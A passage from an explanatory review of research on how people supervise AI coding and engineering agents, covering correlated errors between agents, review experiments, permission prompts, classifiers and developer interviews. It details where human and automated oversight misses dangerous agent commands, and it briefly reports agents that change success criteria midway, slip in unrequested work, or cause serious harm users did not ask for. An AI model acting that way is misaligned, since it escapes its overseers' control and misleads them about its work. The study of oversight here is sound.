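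Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only a tenth of the ordinary images contained one. The students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 images with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. Airports already use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. A software team could plant known defects in its review queue.

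There are two reasons not to expect too much from planting defects. First, a later experiment by Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped mainly with targets of the same kind, so the planted defects would have to resemble the ones the agent reviewer misses. The team knows least about those, though defects that escaped earlier reviews would be a good place to start. Second, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

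Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer targets overall when they searched an image themselves before seeing the computer's marks. An engineer could likewise read a change before opening the agent reviewer's comments.

It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to engineering. A reviewer has to understand a program or a load path, which is quite different from spotting a shape. Caruso and colleagues also describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right, and code reviewers rarely get that feedback. Experiments that measure how often people catch agents' mistakes are better evidence than an estimate based on X-ray studies.

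### What agreement between agents proves

Some engineers give the same question to two agents and treat agreement as confirmation. Agreement is weaker evidence the more often both agents are wrong on the same question.

Suppose two agents each answer a yes/no question, such as whether a beam is strong enough, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and they are right in 81/82 = 98.8% of those. Now suppose both are wrong in 6% of cases. Each is then wrong alone in 4%, so both are right in 86%. They agree in 92% of cases and are right in 86/92 = 93.5% of those, which is only a little better than the 90% from asking one agent.

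Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap through the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between the errors, ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two agents that are each right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Agents agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
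| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 86.7% | 96.1% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

The middle rows are realistic. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading answers from the models' internal activity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The 6% in the example is therefore worse than average but within Kohli's range.

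Adding more agents helps less when their votes are correlated. Kohli calculates how many independent votes k correlated votes are equivalent to with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between votes. For nine models with ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their votes had been independent. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the models' errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, and results could be better for engineering questions with definite answers.

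Models share errors on questions with definite answers too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model is wrong. The result rests on only 17 problems that every model failed, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. On coding tasks that Chen graded by running the code, the figure was 7.9%.

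Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing agents from different companies made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Mixing model families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The accuracy of the two models matters more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Even at a correlation of 0.8, though, two agents that are each right 99% of the time are right in 99.2% of the cases where they agree. As agents improve, their agreement becomes safer to rely on but adds less to what one agent already provides.

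Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten they also accept the true one, which exposes the error. In the other four they accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. An engineer could ask two agents whether a connection is strong enough and then, in fresh sessions, whether it is too weak. Contradictory answers would reveal an error, but the agents could answer consistently and still be wrong about whether the connection is safe.

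### Counting the same evidence twice

People can make a similar mistake when they combine an agent's answer with their own view. An engineer who uses a rule of thumb to judge a floor adequate may feel more confident when the agent agrees, even if the agent used the same rule. Economists call this treatment of overlapping evidence as independent *correlation neglect*.

Suppose the rule of thumb favours "adequate" by 4 to 1, but the engineer saw cracks on a site visit that favour "inadequate" by 8 to 1. Together they favour "inadequate" by 2 to 1. If she counts the rule twice, once for herself and once for the agent, it favours "adequate" by 16 to 1 and outweighs the cracks, so she misjudges a floor she would have judged correctly without the agent.

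Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this with three quantities. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, awareness α is how far she allows for the overlap, and trust β is the weight she gives the AI relative to the ideal. They show that if she ignores the overlap completely (α = 0), a more capable AI can make her decisions worse when λ > 1 − β/2. At full trust (β = 1), this can happen once she has more than half of the AI's evidence. Lower trust gives some protection, because she then gives less weight to the evidence she counts twice.

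Their data come from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people lost some accuracy by trusting the AI too little. They gave its information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved, and the stronger of the two AIs would have done better alone. At such low trust, a more capable AI does harm only if the overlap exceeds 86%. The data give little indication of how far people noticed the overlap, and engineers who have worked with good agents for months may trust them much more.

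### Choosing what a person should see

If people can't check everything, someone has to decide which work they check. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses two arrangements, one that combines the person's answer with the model's and another that gives each case to either the person or the model. The paper uses calibration in its statistical sense, in which answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

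Combining the answers loses information about how sure the person is. She may be almost certain about one beam and barely decided about another, but if she marks both "adequate", a program that receives only her verdicts can't distinguish them. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the methods they studied preserve the model's calibration but not the person's.

Giving each case to either the engineer or the agent avoids this loss, but a rule then has to predict which of them will do better. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of changes to a payment system and the engineer on 85%, so a simple rule gives them all to the agent. A fifth of the changes involve an old contract that only the engineer remembers. On these she is right 95% of the time and the agent 60%, while on the rest the agent is right 97.5% of the time. Sending her only the changes that involve the contract would make the team right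 97% of the time, but a program with no information about the contract can't identify them. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the rule needs finer calibration as the person's expertise grows, and no rule can be good enough when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe.

How much work to send for human review also depends on how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates the share of cases that people must review for a company's agents to meet a reliability target. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share rose by 23 percentage points to 76%, and 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. With weaker reviewers, the work that skips review has to be more reliable, so less work can skip it. A company that simply assumes its reviewers are right 90% of the time may therefore let through a lot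 of work it should have checked.

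## Experiments on whether people catch agents' mistakes

### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people stop a harmful command when a coding agent asks for permission to run it. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. The firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the automatic check that replaces permission prompts in Claude Code's "auto mode".

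The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Only the classifier stopped 800 of them, and only the tester stopped six. Both must therefore have stopped 137 (937 − 800, or 143 − 6), which leaves 110 that both missed:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
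| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked only what the classifier let through, they would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. This fits the earlier warning that the defects an automatic reviewer misses may also be harder for people to find, although the 5% is based on only six caught commands, too few to give a precise rate.

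People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on complacency and on rare targets would predict such a drop. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random. If it didn't, hasty testers could account for some of the drop, because they would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

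The testers may have been worse at catching mistakes than engineers would be on their own projects. They had no stake in the work, so they would have lost nothing if an agent had deleted a database. They also didn't know the system as well as its owners would, so a command that an owner would recognise as disastrous may have looked routine to them. But people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

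Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A slightly favourable set-up could not explain a gap of 800 to six, but the comparison counts only missed dangers. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its classifier blocked in the experiment.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways and a language model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

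### Three ways to miss a mistake

A tester who approved the dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without realising what it would do. A test in which people gave the same commands their full attention would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't describe one. The decline within a session suggests that many testers weren't reading the commands, since people don't forget what a command does after 50 prompts. But fatigue can't explain why the rate was only 17% at the start.

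In longer work, such as a code review, people can also miss a mistake because they are reading carefully in the wrong place. Changing the order of the work may help them, while fewer and more meaningful requests may help people who have stopped looking. Neither change will help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the work.

People do not seem to review work less carefully just because they know an AI wrote it. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people reviewed human-written code with planted faults, and some of them saw parts of it labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny and spent more time on it. The kind of request may matter more, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of proposed plans.

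### How an AI review steers the reader

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when reviewers start from an AI's comments. They planted flaws in small programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review them in three conditions. In the first, the developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

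| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review naming every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

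GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted flaws on average. The serious flaws it missed included a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised but found few further planted flaws themselves. Their reviews were longer than when they worked alone, but mostly because of minor points. On average, they kept about seven of GPT-4's issues and added fewer than five of their own, compared with almost eight when working alone. The differences in time and confidence were too small to rule out chance, so the AI review saved no measurable time.

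The developers covered about as many lines per review as before, but different developers now commented on the same lines. This matters most to a team that has two people review each change, because the team expects the second reviewer to notice something the first did not. If both start from the same AI review, what they miss will overlap more, much as the errors of similar language models do.

In an earlier experiment with 106 people, cited by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. An agent's summary of its own changes could have a similar effect by drawing attention to whatever it mentions first.

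There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Tufano and colleagues warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few. The programs had at most 528 lines, and none came from the developers' own projects. GPT-4 is also an old model now. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) found that a version of it raised only 10% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. But the best agent tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) caught 71.9% of known bugs in its top five comments.

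Developers who followed the complete review missed almost none of the planted flaws, which gives some idea of what better tools would change. Being steered by the AI therefore does harm only when the AI leaves out a serious flaw. Yang and colleagues found that review agents do worse on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code, and a person working through the agent's comments is probably less likely to look there too.

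Tufano and colleagues recommend that people read the code before they see the AI's review. This recommendation follows from their results, but they did not test this order, and it would not save time.

### Choosing among AI-generated drones

Code reviewers read the code they judge, but a mechanical engineer may have to choose among many generated designs using only their pictures and performance figures. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) studied this choice with 156 university students, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking a mechanical engineering design course.

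The students had to pick the best AI-generated drone design for a job such as monitoring wildfires, which called for long hovering, a fast climb and carrying at least ten kilograms of equipment. The three problems offered two, eight and 16 designs. For each problem, the students chose using 3D renderings alone, performance figures alone, and both together. The researchers simulated the flights and ranked the designs by hover time, total lift, carrying capacity and cost, weighted equally.

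The students chose best when they saw only the numbers, and adding the renderings made their choices worse. In the problem with two designs, the better drone could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kilograms, compared with 212 seconds and 27 kilograms for the other. It also cost less, but it looked odd. Of the 155 students who picked it from the numbers alone, 55 switched to the ordinary-looking drone when they also saw the renderings. They rejected a good AI design because of its appearance, so over-reliance was not the problem here.

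Whether they were wrong depends on how much one trusts the simulator. The instructions told them to use their engineering judgement and consider cross-winds, and warned that a design might not work in real life. But the ranking ignored cross-winds, vibration and maintenance. One student rejected the design with the best figures because "I don't think it would actually work in real life". An experienced engineer who said that might have noticed a real problem that the simulator missed, and the experiment would still have counted the choice as an error. Pictures clearly change people's choices, but it is less clear that they make those choices worse.

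Accuracy was also lower with more designs. Working from the figures alone, 66 students found the best of the 16 designs. A random guess is right half the time with two designs but 1 time in 16 with sixteen, so chance explains part of the drop. The three problems also had different requirements, and the researchers did not vary the number of designs separately from them.

Xu and colleagues suggest showing engineers the numbers first and the renderings later. This makes sense for comparing designs that all address the right problem. It would work poorly for the beam with the misread span, because an engineer is most likely to notice that error in the drawing. The participants were also students, so the experiment provides little evidence about how engineers with years of practice would choose, and this section includes no comparable experiment from civil or structural engineering.

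### Expertise, trust and delegation

If people miss mistakes because they lack knowledge, experts should catch more of them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-analysis task with the same coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the others were software engineers, product managers and designers. All 20 had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a hiring test that applicants have several days to complete.

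The data contained no record of who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so the model needed a stand-in for that record. When the researchers simply gave the agent the task, it made an error called *label leakage*. It might, for instance, define "leavers" as people with few meetings and little email, and then predict who would leave from their meetings and email. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own definition. A structural engineer would make a similar mistake by checking a solver's result against a "hand calculation" that an agent had copied from the solver.

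Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had label leakage. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four of them were classed as experts. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it.

Experts understood what they had produced better than novices did, averaging 51% on questions about their own model and data, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero after handing most of the work to the agent. One of them gave the task to three more agents and ran out of time before he could review the result.

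The researchers also gave participants flawed work to review without AI. More than half caught most of the flaws that were plain from the text, and 70% noticed that an analysis of a software tool's adoption wrongly left out the people who hadn't adopted it. But almost nobody caught the flaws that required comparing a claim with its evidence. All 20 participants missed a passage that interpreted a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. Most data scientists know what a correlation near zero means, so the participants probably missed the error mainly because they didn't check the sentence against the number.

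People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in the result (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. If a manager asks engineers how sure they are of an agent's output, their answers may therefore mostly reflect how much they trust agents.

How much people actually delegated mattered more. The researchers rated each person's involvement on a five-level scale. People who stayed more involved understood their work better (0.73) but finished less of it (−0.59). Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had predicted, and none were more involved. But their predictions described their usual work, and some people may work differently on an unfamiliar task.

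Two participants tried to have the agents do the checking. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete work but did not find the label leakage in it.

Twenty people from one company are too few to settle these questions, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They also measured expertise by self-report. The half-hour limit left little time for review, so the experiment is better evidence of how people work under pressure than of what these people could find in a day.

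In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) measured trust by how people behaved in trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for the team without asking. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question, but the players could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

The players used muting fairly well. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have without it, and that together the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted too late in 73% of cases, sometimes after the agent had already lost them points. They muted too early less often, but when they did, it was by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game.

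Trivia players learn immediately whether an agent was right, but engineers often don't, because a wrong assumption in a merged change or an approved design may take months to surface. If people who get immediate feedback are still slow to withdraw their trust, engineers are likely to take even longer.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step to the work that makes people think before they accept an answer. In medicine, the step can be a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. With AI, the best-known version has people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

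*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some people worked without the AI, and others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. The rest used one of the forcing designs, which required them to answer first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or made them click a button to see it.

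| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestion. Forcing hardly changed their overall score because the AI was usually right, and the averages suggest that forcing lowered scores on those questions by roughly five percentage points, which cancelled out the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, such as when checking whether a beam is large enough.

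The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People also tended to prefer and trust the versions in which they did worse when the AI was wrong. Firms that let engineers choose their own tools may therefore end up without the safeguard.

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups spotted the right ingredient more often with forcing, rising from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the first group became clearly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

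In the second part of the trivia tournament, skilled people used the answer-first method. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers and explanations, and then made a final choice. Gor and colleagues found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. These rates are low, but every team answered first, so there is no comparison with teams that didn't.

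Committing to an answer also has a drawback. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of the agents gave the same answer, the teams failed to use the correct answer available to them 64.5% of the time. Stronger teams were especially prone to this. An engineer who has written down a beam depth of 400 millimetres could be misled in the same way if one agent gives 400 and another gives 600. She would do better to find out what the second agent did differently than to go with the majority.

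Cognitive forcing can also come before the work starts, when an agent presents its plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge AI plans and drafts for writing tasks such as summarising an article. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before their final judgement, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

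Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet people thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose such tools by popularity alone.

The question about assumptions suits software plans well. In the web shop example, an engineer asked what the plan assumes about failed logins would have to consider whether the failures must be consecutive. Otherwise she might approve the step because it sounds like what she asked for. But the experiment's result may not carry over to her work, because she would be checking a program, while the participants judged short pieces of writing that anyone can follow.

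None of these forcing trials involved engineers checking an agent's work, so the case for using the method in engineering depends on how well it suits each kind of failure. Requiring people to give their own answer makes it harder for them to skip the check. It can also keep them from looking only where the AI points, provided that they form their own view of the whole change before they open its comments. But it can't supply knowledge they lack. A structural engineer who estimates a beam's depth before reading the agent's report will notice an implausible result only if her estimate is roughly right, and a graduate who has never sized a beam may take the disagreement as proof that the agent knows better.

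## Interviews with and observation of engineers who supervise agents

Researchers have interviewed developers, watched them work and read what they write online to learn how they decide what to check, when to check it and what to leave to the agent. Developers make these decisions themselves at work, whereas in an experiment, researchers plant an error and count who finds it.

### Four forms of oversight

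For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the result. The researchers had asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, so these categories partly reflect the questions.

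Interviews like these can show that a practice exists and why people adopted it, but not how common it is. Nobody inspected the participants' code, so the interviews also cannot show whether the practice catches errors. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and most had such generous access to AI that cost hardly affected how they supervised it. Beginners or developers on a tight budget may work quite differently.

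Some participants limited the agent by keeping a file of standing instructions in the project, listing things it must never delete, or confining it to an isolated test environment. Others left the default settings alone, and one had no choice because another team had configured the agent. A firm limit only covers failures that someone has foreseen, but it works even when nobody is paying attention, which matters because people stop few dangerous commands at permission prompts.

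In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan, discuss it, and divide the work into pieces small enough to test separately. Sometimes the developer writes the few crucial lines of code and lets the agent do the rest. The hard part is knowing how much to spell out. One participant described a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may build only that, but an experienced programmer would see that the program also needs a setting for the length of the stop. If the developer has to explain every such point, she may as well write the program herself.

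*Buildrix* (2026), which compares agents with engineers on real building-engineering tasks, suggests that clear instructions are worth the effort. A clear, structured request raised the agents' average score from 27 to 75 and mattered more than the choice of model. The pilot had only eight tasks, though, and it doesn't show how often busy engineers write such requests.

Most participants rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because participants had already split the work into small tasks. An agent finished each one quickly, so it was easier to check the result than to follow the steps. Participants also had reasons to doubt that watching would help. One estimated that 10% of the time, agents were wrong about why they had done something but still sounded confident. Another found that correcting an agent after it had gone wrong didn't help, and that it was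 better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Park and colleagues later saw developers leave agents alone on longer work too, so small tasks can't be the whole explanation. Leaving an agent alone is reasonable if the developer can undo whatever it does. But if the agent can delete a customer database, reviewing its work afterwards is too late, and the developer needs a limit that prevents the deletion.

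Participants talked most about reviewing finished work, and how thoroughly they did it depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Reviewing is slow partly because the reviewer didn't write the code. One participant spent quite a while working out how a program worked to make a very small change, something like a font size. When an agent corrects one fault, it may also change other things, so developers feel they have to review everything again. Each round of repairs adds to the interaction time that limits how many agents one person can run.

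### Four shortcuts in review

Developers who can't read all the code judge it by something easier to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four such shortcuts. The researchers disagreed at first about whether the shortcuts were risks or ways of coping, but came to see them as imperfect but necessary. A shortcut's risk depends largely on what else would reveal an error it misses.

Some developers check the agent's plan carefully and assume that the work will follow it. One participant looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between. Checking the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding early, and relying on it is reasonable when something else checks that the agent followed it. A developer quoted by Park and colleagues defines a task as done when a named test passes and nothing outside a named file has changed, which a script can verify. Without such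 a check, relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it. Other developers in the same study complained of agents that changed the criteria partway through or slipped in extra work. Plans also leave things out, and the agent guesses at them.

Developers also treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One participant argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. The argument is sound, but those conditions are very hard to meet. Tests are most convincing when a person has checked them against the original request and the task, such as converting dates between formats, has a clear right answer, and least convincing when the agent wrote them from its own code, as in the account-lockout example. Tests of what a program does may also be weak evidence that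 it is secure or easy to maintain. A failed test is more informative than a passed one because it helps the developer find the problem.

A third shortcut is to skim the work and expect any problem to stand out. One participant read the names and inputs of all the functions before submitting code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing file, an unnecessary function or two parts that should not be connected, but it is unlikely to reveal a wrong number or a slightly wrong condition. It is also weak evidence that the work is correct when the developer only compares the work with the agent's own summary, because both may be based on the same mistake.

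Skimming an agent's work can reveal little outside software too, as in factory modeling. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built simulations of production systems from written specifications. The remaining errors that triggered no warning came from misreading the specification rather than misusing the simulator. The models in the industrial case had 87 to 402 elements. Agents structured the same workshop in different ways, so a reviewer could not just look for a familiar layout. The paper recommends testing how a model behaves. For instance, an engineer could stop one machine in the simulation and see whether parts pile up in front of it.

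Developers tend to trust agents with work that is unfamiliar to them. One participant, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". An experienced programmer can follow much of the logic in a new language but will probably miss mistakes specific to that language. Relying on such a review is reasonable if mistakes would do little harm, or if a colleague who knows the language also reviews the code. Otherwise, developers rely on the agent where they are least able to notice its mistakes, and their unfamiliarity with a language is no evidence that the agent knows it well. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence because different models often make the same mistakes.

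Using several of these shortcuts on the same task adds little protection if the plan is wrong, because the code, the tests and the summary will all match the plan. The developer would do better to combine the plan with a check that doesn't derive from it, such as trying the finished feature and comparing it with the customer's original request.

### One task through seven stages

Park and colleagues watched 19 developers work with their usual agents on tasks from their own projects, for about 40 minutes each. Afterwards the developers drew diagrams of how they supervised. From the sessions and the diagrams, the researchers derived seven stages:

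| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria, often revising them with an agent | Monitor or Wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's work and sometimes comments on it | Wait or Review, or back to Plan if the approach is wrong |
| Wait | Does something else | Monitor or Review |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what she wanted | Teach or Manual Fix, or the next task |
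| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or Wait |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction herself | Review |
| Update Assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that guide later work | Plan for the next task |

Sheridan's scheme for earlier automation had no separate stages for waiting or for reviewing finished work. It did have a stage for turning the plan into commands, which is largely unnecessary with agents because they can act on a plan stated in ordinary language.

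Suppose the engineer now has to let the web shop's customers unlock their accounts through an emailed link. She writes that each link must work only once and expire after 30 minutes, and that the agent must not touch the payment code (Plan). She has a second agent criticise the plan. Its review points out that the plan doesn't cover a customer who requests two links, so she adds that the second link cancels the first. Then she starts the first agent and turns to other work (Wait). When she checks on it, the agent is rewriting an email template that the shop also uses for invoices, so she tells it to create a separate template and lets it carry on (Monitor). If it had been building on the wrong login system, she would have stopped it and returned to the plan.

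When the agent finishes, the tests pass, and she tries the page herself (Review). She enters an address that has no account, and the page shows a message that no account exists. Strangers could use this message to find out who shops there. She tells the agent to show the same message for every address (Teach), then reviews the result. The email's subject line is clumsy, so she rewrites it herself because that is quicker than explaining what she wants (Manual Fix). She then checks the email again. Finally, she adds a rule to the project's standing instructions that no page may reveal whether an address has an account (Update Assets), so the agent should get this right next time.

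If she had thought of the privacy problem while planning, she could have addressed it in one sentence. Because she found it in review, she had to go through another round of teaching, waiting and reviewing. For this reason, many developers put most of their effort into planning, and some report that agents with a good plan can work for days without interruption. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether more planning saves time overall, and suggest that future studies test this.

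Watching people work is better evidence of what they do than asking them, but the set-up may have influenced the results. The developers had to think aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them more attentive than usual. They also saw Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams and may have borrowed from them. They all had at least three years' experience, and they chose tasks that would fit into a short session. As in the interviews, nobody checked how many errors the developers missed in their reviews.

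### Passing supervision to other agents

Park and colleagues studied how developers supervise agents over longer periods by analysing 102 Reddit threads, which began between May and August 2026 and had 12,912 comments in total. They chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so people with elaborate methods are probably overrepresented. In the first 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about reviewing, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. The counts reflect what developers chose to discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

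Many of these developers have agents supervise other agents. One developer uses agents to notice when another agent gets stuck and to help it. Others have one agent review another's work and send back any problems until it finds no more. The developer has to decide in advance what the reviewing agent should look for, what it should do about a problem and when the cycle should end.

Some developers choose reviewing agents from different companies, hoping they will miss different problems. Research on shared errors suggests this helps less than one might expect. Other developers give each reviewing agent a narrow job, such as looking only for security problems or only for missing tests, because a reviewer that looks for everything tends to give generic advice.

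Developers also use hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at a set point. An agent may disregard a written instruction when it has a lot of other text to consider, but a hook runs every time. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after each edit, so if the edit broke something, the agent finds out before making further changes.

Most of these arrangements leave some decisions to a person. One developer built a relay that passes messages between two agents but stops and alerts the developer when something unusual happens. Another looks at changes only after agents have removed the obvious mistakes, which saves effort, but the remaining defects may be harder to find.

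Developers do some work themselves because explaining it to an agent would take longer. A few also do so to maintain their understanding of the code. One periodically rewrites a risky function or database migration without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Bainbridge recommended similar hands-on practice for plant operators.

### How shallow review could weaken reviewers

If developers learn a codebase partly by reviewing it, they learn less when they skim, and that loss doesn't show in the current change. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory of such effects from what practitioners write. They used these opinions because pull request data had given them contradictory answers. In their own data, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early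 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But another study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

Both findings could be true if people now review more of the agents' changes but review each one less carefully. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if he or she counts as the author.

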